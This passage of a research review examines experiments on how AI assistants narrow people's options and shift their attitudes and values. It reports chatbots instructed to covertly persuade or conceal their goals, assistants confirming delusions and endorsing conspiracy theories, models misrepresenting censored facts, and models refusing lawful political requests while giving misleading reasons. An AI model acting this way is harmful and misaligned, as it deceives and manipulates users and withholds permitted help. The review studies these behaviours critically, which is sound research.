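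*Remembered as Brief* (2026) studies assistants that store a user's preference for short answers and later leave out facts that matter to a decision. A second model, playing a non-expert, read the answers and made a plan. Its plans were harmful in 23% of cases when the preference was stored one way, compared with 20% at baseline. Other ways of storing the preference made no significant difference. The effect is small, but the model playing the non-expert could fill gaps from its own knowledge, which a person asking about an unfamiliar medicine usually can't do.

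### Narrowing that nobody intended

Neither the user who once asked for short answers nor any company told the assistant to hide anything. Something similar can happen when someone looks for a live event. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) had 362 residents of New York and New Jersey choose an event from a catalog of about 4,000. One group used a search box and menus for date and event type, another used only a chatbot, and a third group had both. The chatbot had no sponsor and returned the events that best matched what the person typed.

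To measure how much people valued their choice, the researchers asked them to choose between a ticket and a series of cash amounts up to $50. One in twenty people received what they chose.

| | Menus | Chatbot only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories searched, out of three | 1.87 | 1.10 | 1.62 |
| Average value of chosen event | $27.93 | $24.97 | $30.44 |
| Satisfaction with event, out of 7 | 5.88 | 5.32 | 6.04 |
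| Minutes spent searching | 2.75 | 3.57 | 2.91 |

The only statistically significant difference in value was between the chatbot alone and both tools together. The loss was concentrated among people with no particular event in mind, who valued their choice about $16 less with the chatbot alone than with menus. The menus showed what the catalog contained, while people using the chatbot could search only for things they thought of. One chatbot user asked for food events, but the catalog had none. Chatbot users were also more likely to choose one of the first ten results (63%, compared with 49% for menus).

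The departure share would be about zero in all three groups, as with the nurse's list of three jobs. Satisfaction did fall, unlike in the book experiment. But a company that offered only the chatbot would see an average of 5.32 out of 7 and might well be pleased, since that score looks low only when compared with the other two groups.

Allu and Kagan caution that searching more categories may not have made people value their events more, since keener shoppers may do both. They also found no difference between an older model and two newer ones, but this result has limited generality because all three models received the same search results and differed only in how they wrote the reply. An assistant that began by listing the three categories might have avoided much of the problem.

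Unintended influence can also affect the comparison group. On topics that liberals usually support, the neutral chatbot in Fisher and colleagues' experiment moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction. The liberal chatbot seemed to have no effect because people who talked to it ended up with about the same views as those who talked to the neutral one. Comparison with a group that talked to no chatbot would have shown that both chatbots influenced people.

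In an experiment, the researchers know which steering is deliberate because they wrote the instructions, but a user who gets a narrow list can't tell whether a sponsor influenced it or the search tool was poor. The difference matters mainly for the remedy. A regulator can forbid hidden instructions to promote certain books, but that approach wouldn't work for the events chatbot, because no one had instructed it to steer users.

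### When an AI agent makes the choice

Some people now let an AI agent choose for them, so they may never see the options. In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) compared agents' choices with people's own. They measured distinctiveness (how unpopular a person's picks are with everyone else) and diversity (how widely one person's picks range).

Their first study used the Facebook profiles of 1,000 people. GPT-4o repeatedly chose between two pages that the same person followed, and the researchers compared its choices with random draws from the same pairs. The agent slightly favored more popular pages, by 0.21 standard deviations for a generic agent and 0.08 for one with a profile of the user. Because the user already followed both pages, either choice fit their known preferences. Checking any single choice would have found nothing wrong, since the bias toward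 popular pages appeared only across dozens of choices.

In the second study, 348 people picked movies, books and podcasts from lists of 150, and agents picked from the same lists. The generic agent's choices were 2.2 standard deviations less distinctive than people's own, but slightly more diverse. An agent with a profile drawn from the person's ChatGPT history made choices 0.74 standard deviations more distinctive than the person's own. Its choices were less diverse on one of two measures and about equal on the other. The paper's abstract describes this study as replicating the first, but the result on distinctiveness reversed for personalized agents. The claim that agents make people's choices more alike is therefore well supported only for generic agents. Both studies compare only the picks, so they do not show whether people would have been happy with the agents' choices.

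The people in the second study saw the lists in random order, in an order set by a generic model, or in a personalized order, and this hardly affected what they picked. Agents seem more sensitive to order. *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Bito, Ren and He, 2025) found that the order of the candidates can strongly influence what a model recommends. The favored position varies. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), six models chose among three products, and being listed first lowered a product's chances by 16 to 37 percentage points. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models answering questions with many options increasingly favored the early ones as the list grew.

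More reasoning does not reliably protect agents from being steered by how options are presented. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested 3,600 agents running on six models in a simulated grocery store. Preselected products and cues about what other shoppers do both changed what the agents bought. Agents set to reason at length were less affected by the preselected products but more affected by the social cues.

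A store that exploits these weaknesses has power over the customer even if it never communicates with her. If she asked for coffee and got it, she has no reason to complain. Agents are easier to study than people in one respect, because a researcher can repeat the same purchase many times with different layouts. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) did this 1,000 times for each product category, shuffling the products' positions.

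### Whether a shortlist can widen choice

One could object that any assistant has to filter, since users don't want to read about 4,000 events, and that people compare only a few options when they shop without an assistant. Short lists can also help the agents. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market, customers did worse when their agents received 100 search results instead of three. The loss was 4.3% with GPT-4o and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

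Some evidence also suggests that assistants widen what people find. The personalized agents in Matz and colleagues' second study picked less popular items than the participants did. An observational study, *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026), found that assistants' recommendations led people to look up brands they had shown no earlier interest in. An audit, *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), found AI summaries less partisan than the articles they summarized. However, people who had only the events chatbot searched fewer categories than people with menus. Those who had both tools searched as many categories as those with menus alone, so the narrowing came from removing the menus rather than from adding the chatbot.

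Filtering is not a harm in itself, and the full list is often an unfair baseline, as the objection says. But a system can widen someone's options and still have power over which one she takes. The neutral and persuading book chatbots searched the same catalog, and both could have introduced readers to books they had never heard of, but the persuading one sent far more readers to sponsored titles.

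Researchers do not yet know how often today's assistants widen or narrow choice overall. The shopping experiments lasted about ten minutes and involved books and event tickets, not insurance or jobs. The newest model they used, GPT-5.4, came out in March 2026. The experiments also limited how the comparison groups could search. Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look up books on the web, and Allu and Kagan's participants searched a single catalog. To measure widening, a researcher would have to let the comparison group search as they normally do, by asking friends, visiting shops and using several websites, and record every option each person came across.

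## Experiments on AI that changes what people want or value

An assistant that steers a reader to a sponsored book changes what she buys, but it may not change what she wants from a book. To show preference-shaping, an experiment has to measure something closer to what people want than their purchases, and compare it with what they would have wanted without the AI system. Researchers have measured four different things, not all of them preferences.

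An attitude is a view for or against something specific, such as the death penalty. A moral judgment is a verdict on an act, such as how wrong it is for a manager to promote a relative who performs badly. A value is a general goal, such as success or security, that a person ranks against other goals and applies in many situations. A want is a desire for something a person could have or do, such as a promotion.

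Changes in values and wants count as preference-shaping by definition, but changes in attitudes and moral judgments may not, because a new belief alone can produce them. Someone might turn against the death penalty because she has come to care more about mercy, which is a change in her values, or because she has read that it does not deter murder, which changes only her beliefs. For the nurse choosing between two jobs, a new belief would change the score she gives a job for pay, while a new value would change the weight she puts on pay. Lukes's third dimension of power includes both kinds of change, since he counts the power to mislead, but a study that finds only a changed attitude has not shown that anyone's preferences changed.

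### Autocomplete and opinions on policy

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether biased autocomplete suggestions change the opinions of people who write with them. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. Some wrote unaided. Others saw suggestions from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favor the tests, and could accept a suggestion by pressing the tab key. A third group read a list of the model's arguments before writing and saw no suggestions.

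Afterward, everyone gave their opinion on a five-point scale, in a set of questions that also covered unrelated topics. People who had written with the biased assistant were almost half a point closer to its position than people who had written alone. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list, and since both contained the same arguments, new information probably does not explain the whole shift. This does not show that people's values changed, because writing alongside the arguments might have made them think about those arguments more.

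The second experiment, with 1,097 people, used GPT-4 and covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant suggested that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The researchers had asked for participants' opinions weeks earlier. Opinions moved from that baseline toward the positions the assistant suggested, while the control group's did not.

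These results fit an earlier experiment by Maurice Jakesch, one of the same researchers. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those with a biased assistant were twice as likely as those without AI to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant.

About 30% of the people who had the assistant in the 2026 study's first experiment accepted none of its suggestions. An acceptance rate, which counts how often people take what an AI system offers, would detect no influence on them. Accounts of the study leave unclear whether the researchers found a shift in this group separately. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, writes that the shift occurred "even among" this group, which implies that they did. But Williams-Ceci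 told Dolan that attitudes shifted "even including" these people, and Science News also describes a group that includes them. If the 30% had not changed, a shift of 0.64 points among the other 70% would still give an average shift of about 0.45 for the whole group.

Even a separate estimate for people who accepted no suggestions would be hard to interpret, because participants decided for themselves whether to accept any. People who reject every argument for standardized tests may already oppose them, in which case comparing them with the whole control group would understate the assistant's influence. If they instead already agreed and had plenty to say, the same comparison would overstate it. Comparing each person's opinion before and after writing, which the second experiment allows, would be a fairer test. The study is therefore good evidence that biased suggestions shift opinions on average,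 but weaker evidence that they shift the opinions of people who accept none of them.

Williams-Ceci offers several possible explanations for the shift. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, or infer their opinions from it, or the biased arguments may come to mind more easily. The first two could apply to someone who accepts no suggestions but expresses a suggested idea in her own words. These explanations do not establish how long the change lasts, and the experiments did not test it.

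Demand effects, in which participants guess what the researchers expect and answer accordingly, are not a major concern here. The unrelated questions hid the study's purpose, and roughly three quarters of the participants who had the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. Since they saw no bias, they were unlikely to be adjusting their answers to match it.

### Assistants that recommend nothing

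Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested assistants that had no position to promote. They also measured values directly, so their study is more relevant to preference-shaping than the autocomplete experiments are.

Two hundred American adults each read three dilemmas that people had posted online. One poster, for example, was deciding whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay with a partner who liked their current city. After each dilemma, participants wrote advice and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers told the models to act as a thinking partner and not to recommend a decision or advocate for any values. The instructions didn't mention any specific values. The other 50 instead read a fixed AI-written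 text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

The questionnaire comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who sorts values into four groups. Openness to change (O) covers independence and novelty, self-enhancement (E) covers achievement and power, conservation (C) covers security and tradition, and self-transcendence (T) covers concern for others. Rahman and colleagues combined people's scores, on a scale from 1 to 6, into a measure of personal focus:

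F = (4O + 3E)/7 − (C + T)/2

The 4 and 3 are the numbers of questions about openness and self-enhancement. F is positive when someone gives more weight to her own interests than to her relations with others, and negative when she gives less. Every group's average F was negative at the start.

Right after the conversation, F had risen more with each AI than with the fixed text, by 0.43 points for ChatGPT (0.51 standard deviations), 0.38 for Claude (0.46) and 0.31 for Gemini (0.37). These are small to medium effects. After the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the differences were close to zero.

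The rise in F came mainly from self-enhancement. F is a difference, so it can rise without anyone caring less about other people, and participants' ratings of their concern for others barely fell. The conversations seem to have made personal success more prominent without making people selfish.

It is less clear what in the conversations caused this. Rahman and colleagues suggest the individualist values that earlier research has found in commercial models, which is a plausible explanation. But people who talked to an assistant also spent nearly four minutes longer on the dilemma about a stranger's career, and the assistants could raise considerations that the fixed text had left out. The extra time spent thinking might have had the same effect without AI. The agreement between the three models is also weaker support than it looks, because the researchers compared all of them with the same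 50 people.

Demand effects are an unlikely explanation, since the researchers had not told participants they were tracking changes in values, and the assistants gave no hint of an expected answer. The larger gap is that the researchers did not score which way people's advice went, so nobody knows whether participants told the man to take the job more often. The advice reused words and ideas from each person's own conversation more than from someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma.

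### Moral verdicts after two weeks

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong. Participants rated how wrong eight acts were, from 1 to 9, including a judge taking a criminal case although he is friends with the defendant. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to shift the rating without telling participants it was doing so. For the other four, it chatted about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. Two weeks later, 47 participants rated all eight acts once more.

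| What the chatbot did | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Talked about something else (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The study's design may inflate these numbers. The chatbot argued for a higher rating when someone had started below 5 and for a lower one when they had started above it, so it almost always pushed toward the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway, because some of them were extreme by chance (regression to the mean). The study's overall index of persuasion makes this problem worse. It counts every move in the chatbot's direction as persuasion for the acts the chatbot discussed, but for the other acts it counts rises as positive and falls as negative, so drift toward the middle mostly cancels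 out.

Teng and colleagues checked for this by splitting the undiscussed acts according to their first ratings. Over five minutes, ratings did not fall significantly for undiscussed acts first rated above 5, but they did for the discussed acts, so the immediate effect seems real. Between the second rating and the follow-up, however, ratings also fell for the undiscussed acts rated above 5. These two checks do not show how much of the chatbot's effect lasted, because that requires comparing the total change over two weeks for discussed and undiscussed acts with similar first ratings. Teng and colleagues also say that the effect strengthened over the two weeks, but the follow-up ratings did not differ significantly from those right after the conversation.

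The shift toward stricter verdicts was about 1.5 points, which is harder to attribute to drift, but it comes from only 26 people. Demand effects are also a bigger concern here than in the autocomplete study. Participants answered the same question before and after discussing it for five minutes, so it would not have been hard to guess what the researchers were looking for. This pressure would have been weaker two weeks later, though some participants may have remembered their last answer.

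The study's title refers to moral values, but participants judged particular acts. The chatbot had instructions to raise considerations such as irreversible harm when arguing for a stricter verdict and pressure from circumstances when arguing for a lenient one. Such points can change someone's mind about the judge without changing how much she values fairness. Raising them is closer to selecting facts than to changing what a person cares about. Ratings of how much punishment people deserved changed little, and after two weeks there was no overall difference between the discussed and undiscussed acts. If participants' values had changed, one might expect the punishment ratings to change too.

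### Why one shift faded and the other lasted

Rahman and colleagues found that a shift disappeared within the same session, while Teng and colleagues found one after two weeks. One obvious difference is that Teng's chatbot was meant to change people's minds and Rahman's assistants were not. A chatbot with that goal keeps arguing the same side, and a person who has answered its arguments several times may leave with a conclusion. Without such a goal, an assistant may only draw attention to something for a while.

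The two studies also measured different things: Rahman's measured how people rank general values, and Teng's measured their verdicts on particular acts. A person's ranking of values usually changes over years, though what is on her mind can influence how she reports it on a given day. A verdict on one act is narrower and easier to remember. Teng's follow-up asked about the same acts, whereas Rahman's last questionnaire came after a new dilemma about other people's problems. If participants had gone back to the earlier dilemma about a job in another city, their focus on personal success might have returned.

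Research without AI suggests that values can also stay changed when someone sets out to change them. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise designed to make people care more about others that still had a detectable effect four weeks later. They also cite work in which conversations with a chatbot durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. These findings favor direction as the explanation, but only weakly, because the studies differ in many other ways. A better test would give people either a directed or an undirected conversation about the same dilemma, then measure their values and verdicts at the same intervals.

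Even a ten-minute shift in priorities can matter if someone makes a decision during it. Suppose the nurse accepts a job while talking to an assistant that has made pay and status more prominent to her. Her priorities may return to normal by evening, but she will still have the job. Unlike a lasting change, a temporary one could show up later as regret.

Experiments on attitudes still have short follow-ups, even when their samples are large. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people in total. In the first, chatbots raised support for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition by about 20 percentage points compared with an unrelated video, while a campaign advertisement raised it by 13.5. The researchers measured these large effects immediately after the conversation or video.

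### Whether people notice, and whether warnings help

Most participants in the autocomplete experiments denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking or their arguments. In Rahman and colleagues' study, people's ratings of an assistant's quality, trustworthiness and likeability did not predict how far their values shifted. Teng and colleagues also conclude that their participants were unaware of the influence, but their evidence is that participants found the persuading chatbot about as likable and convincing as the other one. This evidence is weak because people can notice an attempt to persuade them and still like the chatbot.

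In the second experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, some participants read a warning about the AI assistant's bias before writing, and others read one just afterward. Neither warning detectably reduced the shift in participants' attitudes. The researchers had expected the warnings to help, since people may be influenced because they don't notice a bias.

A warning worked much better in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026). In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot moved attitudes by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale when people saw no disclosure, and by 13.1 points when a prominent label said they were talking to an AI. This is not surprising, since at least 98% of people in every group already knew that. A third group also read that the chatbot's goal was to change their opinion,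 and saw its instructions, which told it to conceal that goal. Their attitudes moved by only 6.3 points.

One explanation for the difference is that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed an intention, whereas the autocomplete warning described a bias. But the disclosure does not seem to need much detail. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. A short general warning that people can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively, cut the change in attitudes by about 46%. Also telling people which way the chatbot would argue made no significant further difference.

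Timing is another possible explanation. Williams-Ceci has suggested that warnings may need to appear alongside the biased text, and the strongest result fits this idea. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a model with a harmful hidden goal. An interface that named the model's manipulative tactics during the conversation reduced the shift in beliefs by 78%. One user in a small preliminary study, commenting on the labels, reported having already felt pushed "but I didn't know how". However, Orchinik and Rand's participants read their warning before the conversation, and it still removed nearly half of the effect.

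The kind of influence may matter more than either. A chatbot that argues for a policy makes claims that a wary person can dispute, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people who knew its purpose silently argued back more. With autocomplete, users write the argument themselves, so they have less to argue against. The warning and labels in Salvi and colleagues' book experiment also made no significant difference. The chatbot in that experiment worked partly by describing some books more fully than others, and a reader whom a warning has made doubtful still doesn't have the details it left out.

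The autocomplete experiment could also have been too small to detect a modest benefit from warnings. It divided 1,097 people among a control group and groups with and without warnings. Orchinik and Rand's second experiment had 1,216 people, and the effect of its general warning, though fairly large, fell just short of statistical significance when that experiment was taken alone. The wording of a warning may also matter. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), people doing a medical task were given the same error rate, stated either as a risk of error or as accuracy. The risk wording protected them better from bad advice.

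Demand effects could make the successful disclosures look more effective than they were. Someone who has just read that a chatbot is instructed to change her opinion may not want to admit that it succeeded. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about attitudes minutes later and did not measure any behavior that would be hard to fake. Orchinik and Rand included a decision about where to donate $100 in one of their experiments, but they averaged it with four questions about attitudes. The disclosures probably reduced persuasion, perhaps by less than half, but did not eliminate it.

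### What is known about wants

Very little of this research measures what people want. The closest result comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), which varied how strongly an AI system sought a relationship with its users. Reported intentions to seek AI companionship were 5.83 percentage points higher among people who had talked to relationship-seeking versions than among those who had talked to relationship-avoiding ones, after adjusting for their earlier intentions. The effect was greatest for moderately relationship-seeking versions.

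This looks like preference-shaping that would benefit a company selling companionship, but an intention can also change because a person has learned something. Someone who tries an AI companion and enjoys it may have found a new way to satisfy an old wish for company. To tell the difference, a researcher would need to know whether the person's wish for company had grown or only their opinion of the product had improved.

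It is also hard to tell from people's choices whether their values have changed. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) had 336 people decide on changes to US defense spending with either a neutral chatbot or one that framed the issue in terms of particular values. The framing changed people's budgets, but when it clashed with their own values, some participants held to their original choice more firmly. If the chatbots had been changing values, we might expect them to have persuaded some of these people. The result fits better with framing that appeals to values people already have.

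Other persuasion experiments measure outcomes that mix beliefs and preferences. In one part of *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), OpenAI's o3 model was better than human persuaders at getting people to choose a given proposal. It could do this by changing what people knew or what they valued, and either would produce the same outcome. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) counts changes in preference as belief change, and *DeliberationBench* (2026) measures attitudes to policy proposals. These are reasonable ways to measure persuasion, but a high score is not enough to tell whether a model changed what anyone wants.

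The accountant who gave up the idea of painting talked to her assistant most evenings for a year. Rahman and colleagues' participants had a single conversation of at most ten minutes, and Teng and colleagues' had four persuasive conversations of five minutes each. Neither experiment could show what would happen if an assistant made career success slightly more prominent every evening. The effect might fade each night, or she might gradually come to see herself as someone who cares about her career.

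## Evidence from systems in everyday use

Researchers cannot easily reproduce the accountant's year of evening conversations in a laboratory. But millions of people already ask assistants about their jobs, health and relationships, and the companies that run those assistants have the transcripts.

### What 1.5 million conversations contained

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025 to find out how often a conversation could leave someone *situationally disempowered*. They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are inauthentic, or her actions are misaligned with her values.

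The paper's example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might distort her beliefs by convincing her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her into ranking the economy above nature when those are not her real priorities. Or it might draft a public comment for her that fails to express her view.

Transcripts rarely reveal what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to lead to one of these outcomes. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales. For beliefs, "severe" meant that Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information. For value judgments, it meant that the user systematically handed moral judgment to Claude, and for actions, that the user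 let Claude make many decisions in different parts of life.

Anthropic gives these rates in its own summary of the research:

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases were rare, but on a service with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them could severely distort beliefs. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software.

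The ratings are fairly rough. Claude's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this is a loose test on a four-level scale, because a rater who called every conversation mild would fail only on the severe ones.

The scales for value judgments and actions also depend heavily on the user asking for direction. In Anthropic's example of a distorted value judgment, which is close to the accountant's story, someone deciding whether to quit a job starts to weigh titles or pay above the creative fulfillment she actually values. Yet under the rating scheme, an assistant that subtly influences a user's values while she keeps the final say counts only as "mild". The accountant's conversations would probably have scored "none" or "mild" all year, because she never asked what she should care about and each mention of pensions was sensible by itself.

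Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, because Anthropic keeps these for longer than unrated ones. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift toward those topics cannot explain all of the rise. But the people who leave ratings may also have changed. As models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer users complain about them, and personal conversations make up more of the remaining feedback. Researchers cannot use these data to separate such a change from a real increase.

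### Regret and approval

In some conversations, users returned to say what had happened next. Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had actually taken a distorted action in 0.018% of the 1.5 million conversations, or roughly 270. Typically, the user had sent a partner, relative or romantic interest a message that Claude had drafted, and then regretted it. The researchers' summaries include phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

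Signs of actual distorted beliefs were more common, at 0.048%. Some users adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and then ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of them. Most expressed no regret and kept believing the theories. The researchers found no signs of actual distorted value judgments in the same sample.

That zero is weak evidence, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. Regret appears in a transcript only if the user notices that something went wrong and returns to the conversation to say so. Someone whose values have changed, and who endorses the change, has no regret to report. As a measure, regret therefore has much the same weakness as the departure share.

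Approval is even less reliable. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average on all three scales. Where users had apparently acted on distorted beliefs, approval was still above average. It fell below average only for actual distortions of value judgments and actions, where the signs often included regret. (The rated conversations did contain some cases of distorted value judgments.)

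A company that treated high approval as a sign of safety would therefore pass many of the conversations that most needed checking. This does not prove that people like being disempowered, because users may have been right to appreciate the advice in some of the flagged conversations, and each rating covered a whole conversation, with no alternative answer to compare. But approval ratings cannot be used to distinguish good advice from flattery if people welcome both. Oberman's model of an adviser that gains approval by building reliance shows why training on such ratings could be risky.

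Sharma and colleagues tested part of that risk. Developers often train assistants with a preference model, which predicts which answers people would rate highly. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated up to 32 answers to each, and used a standard preference model to select the highest-scoring one. The share of disempowering answers selected changed little as the number of answers to choose from grew, so this preference model didn't push the assistant toward such answers but didn't reliably remove them either.

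### What the transcripts leave out

Sharma and colleagues had no comparison group. A man who tells Claude that his coworkers are spying on him may have believed it for months, and he might have found equally firm agreement in an online forum. The transcript shows that Claude agreed with him, but not what he would have believed if it had not. Dahl's M therefore cannot be calculated from these data.

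Sharma and colleagues suggest that their rates of actual distortion are probably lower bounds, because most people never report back. This is plausible, but the rates could also be too high. If the rating model wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000, false alarms would account for more than half of the 0.018%. Each transcript stood alone, so the researchers could not follow anyone from one conversation to the next. They published their rating instructions for others to use, but the study covered only one company's assistant and used that company's model to do the rating.

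The main obstacle to detecting agenda control is how Sharma and colleagues define empowerment. They hold that a prisoner, a millionaire and a seriously ill patient can each be empowered within the constraints of their situation if they understand their circumstances and act on their own values. This is a sensible way to study single transcripts, but it takes as given constraints that an assistant might have created.

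The nurse whose assistant hid the two best jobs would score well by this standard. She had accurate beliefs about the three jobs on the list, judged them by her own values and took the one she liked best. She also believed, falsely, that nothing better was available. This could fairly count as an inaccurate belief under the definition, and the scale for beliefs does mention biased information. But the model rating her conversation would have had only the transcript, in which the assistant described three real jobs correctly, and would have needed the full list to know that any were missing.

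Sharma and colleagues say a doctor has the potential to disempower a patient partly because the doctor controls which treatments the patient can get. But none of their three scales measures that kind of control, and they leave the question of narrowed options for future work.

### How auditors decide what an answer should have contained

An auditor can ask many systems the same question and look for what they refuse or leave out. Refusals are easy to count, but counting omissions requires a list of what each answer could have said, and the result depends on what the auditor includes in that list.

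In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from the United States, Europe, Israel, China and Russia to describe 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. Another model then identified which crimes, human rights issues and development goals each description connected with the person. If at least 80% of the models that gave a usable answer mentioned an item, such as an accusation of war crimes, the researchers expected every model to mention it and counted its absence as an omission.

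The models refused only 3.3% of the requests. DeepSeek and Qwen, both Chinese, refused more questions about Chinese figures than about people from elsewhere, and two Russian models refused questions about Russians most often. Wenxiaoyan, from the Chinese company Baidu, seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left out things that most other models mentioned. An audit that counted only refusals would have rated it one of the more open Chinese models.

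Noels and colleagues warn that their mostly Western panel might make other models look worse than they are. The 80% rule can also make models look better than they are. With 14 usable answers, at least 12 models have to mention a fact before it goes on the list. If all three Chinese models left out the same accusation against a Chinese politician, at most 11 models could mention it, so it would not make the list and the audit would record no omission. This could partly explain why the models agreed on a crime for only 9 of 57 Chinese-born figures, compared with 102 of 408 from other Asian countries.

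The models with high omission rates also tended to write shorter answers, and the researchers did not control for length. They did not ask follow-up questions either. A model that left out an accusation when asked to "tell me about" someone might have discussed it in detail if the user had raised it.

An outside record of censorship avoids the problem of shared omissions. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) chose 145 questions about Chinese politics, mostly from three records: events censored on Chinese social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked nine models each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused 10% to 60% of the time, while the others refused no more than about 3% of the time.

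Some answers were worse than refusals, because a reader who didn't already know the facts would have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons. Another, asked about internet censorship, wrote that the government managed the internet lawfully and didn't mention the system that blocks foreign websites.

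Pan and Xu also included 30 less sensitive topics, on which the gap between the two groups of models was much smaller. This counts against the idea that the Chinese models were simply less capable. But testing with a list of topics drawn from past censorship can reveal only the kinds of omission that someone has already documented. It would not help an auditor who suspected that an assistant favored certain insurers.

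The auditor can avoid making a list by changing one detail of a request and comparing the same model's two answers. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and set each one in China, the United States or an invented country, changing only the names of the cities and the government. If a model helps to organize a petition in Atlanta but not in Shanghai, a lack of ability cannot explain the difference.

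Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the request concerned China, and they refused at about the same rate for the American and invented settings. They also refused requests to organize people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the organizing supported the government. This is close to Bachrach and Baratz's idea of keeping a challenge from forming, though here the restriction also covers supporters.

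A simpler comparison in the same study was much less stable. Liu and colleagues estimated that the gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for harmful political requests than for other harmful requests. The difference was not statistically significant and vanished when they left out two of the four American models. Comparing a model with itself is the better design, but it can find only differences between the two versions of a request, so it would miss an assistant that never mentioned petitions at all.

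The problem extends beyond Chinese companies. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about content, tested ten models, including several from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its researchers asked for flyers and poems criticizing governments and leaders around the world. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of those about countries that restrict it. The researchers sent the requests from Australia, so the refusals restricted a user far from the governments being criticized.

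Models often gave misleading reasons for refusing. When asked for a critical flyer about Xi Jinping or the Saudi crown prince, some cited a general policy against criticizing named leaders, but then wrote the flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles. A user who saw only the refusal could not tell that it depended on the country.

The Board could not determine why this happened. Developers might have restricted some topics deliberately, or the models might have learned the pattern from text written under censorship. Research that Mia Osmonbekov (2026) describes in *Fortune* gives some support to the second explanation, because it found that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favorable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. If that explanation is right, a government can influence what an American assistant tells its users without contacting the company, and Lukes could hold a human agent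 responsible after all.

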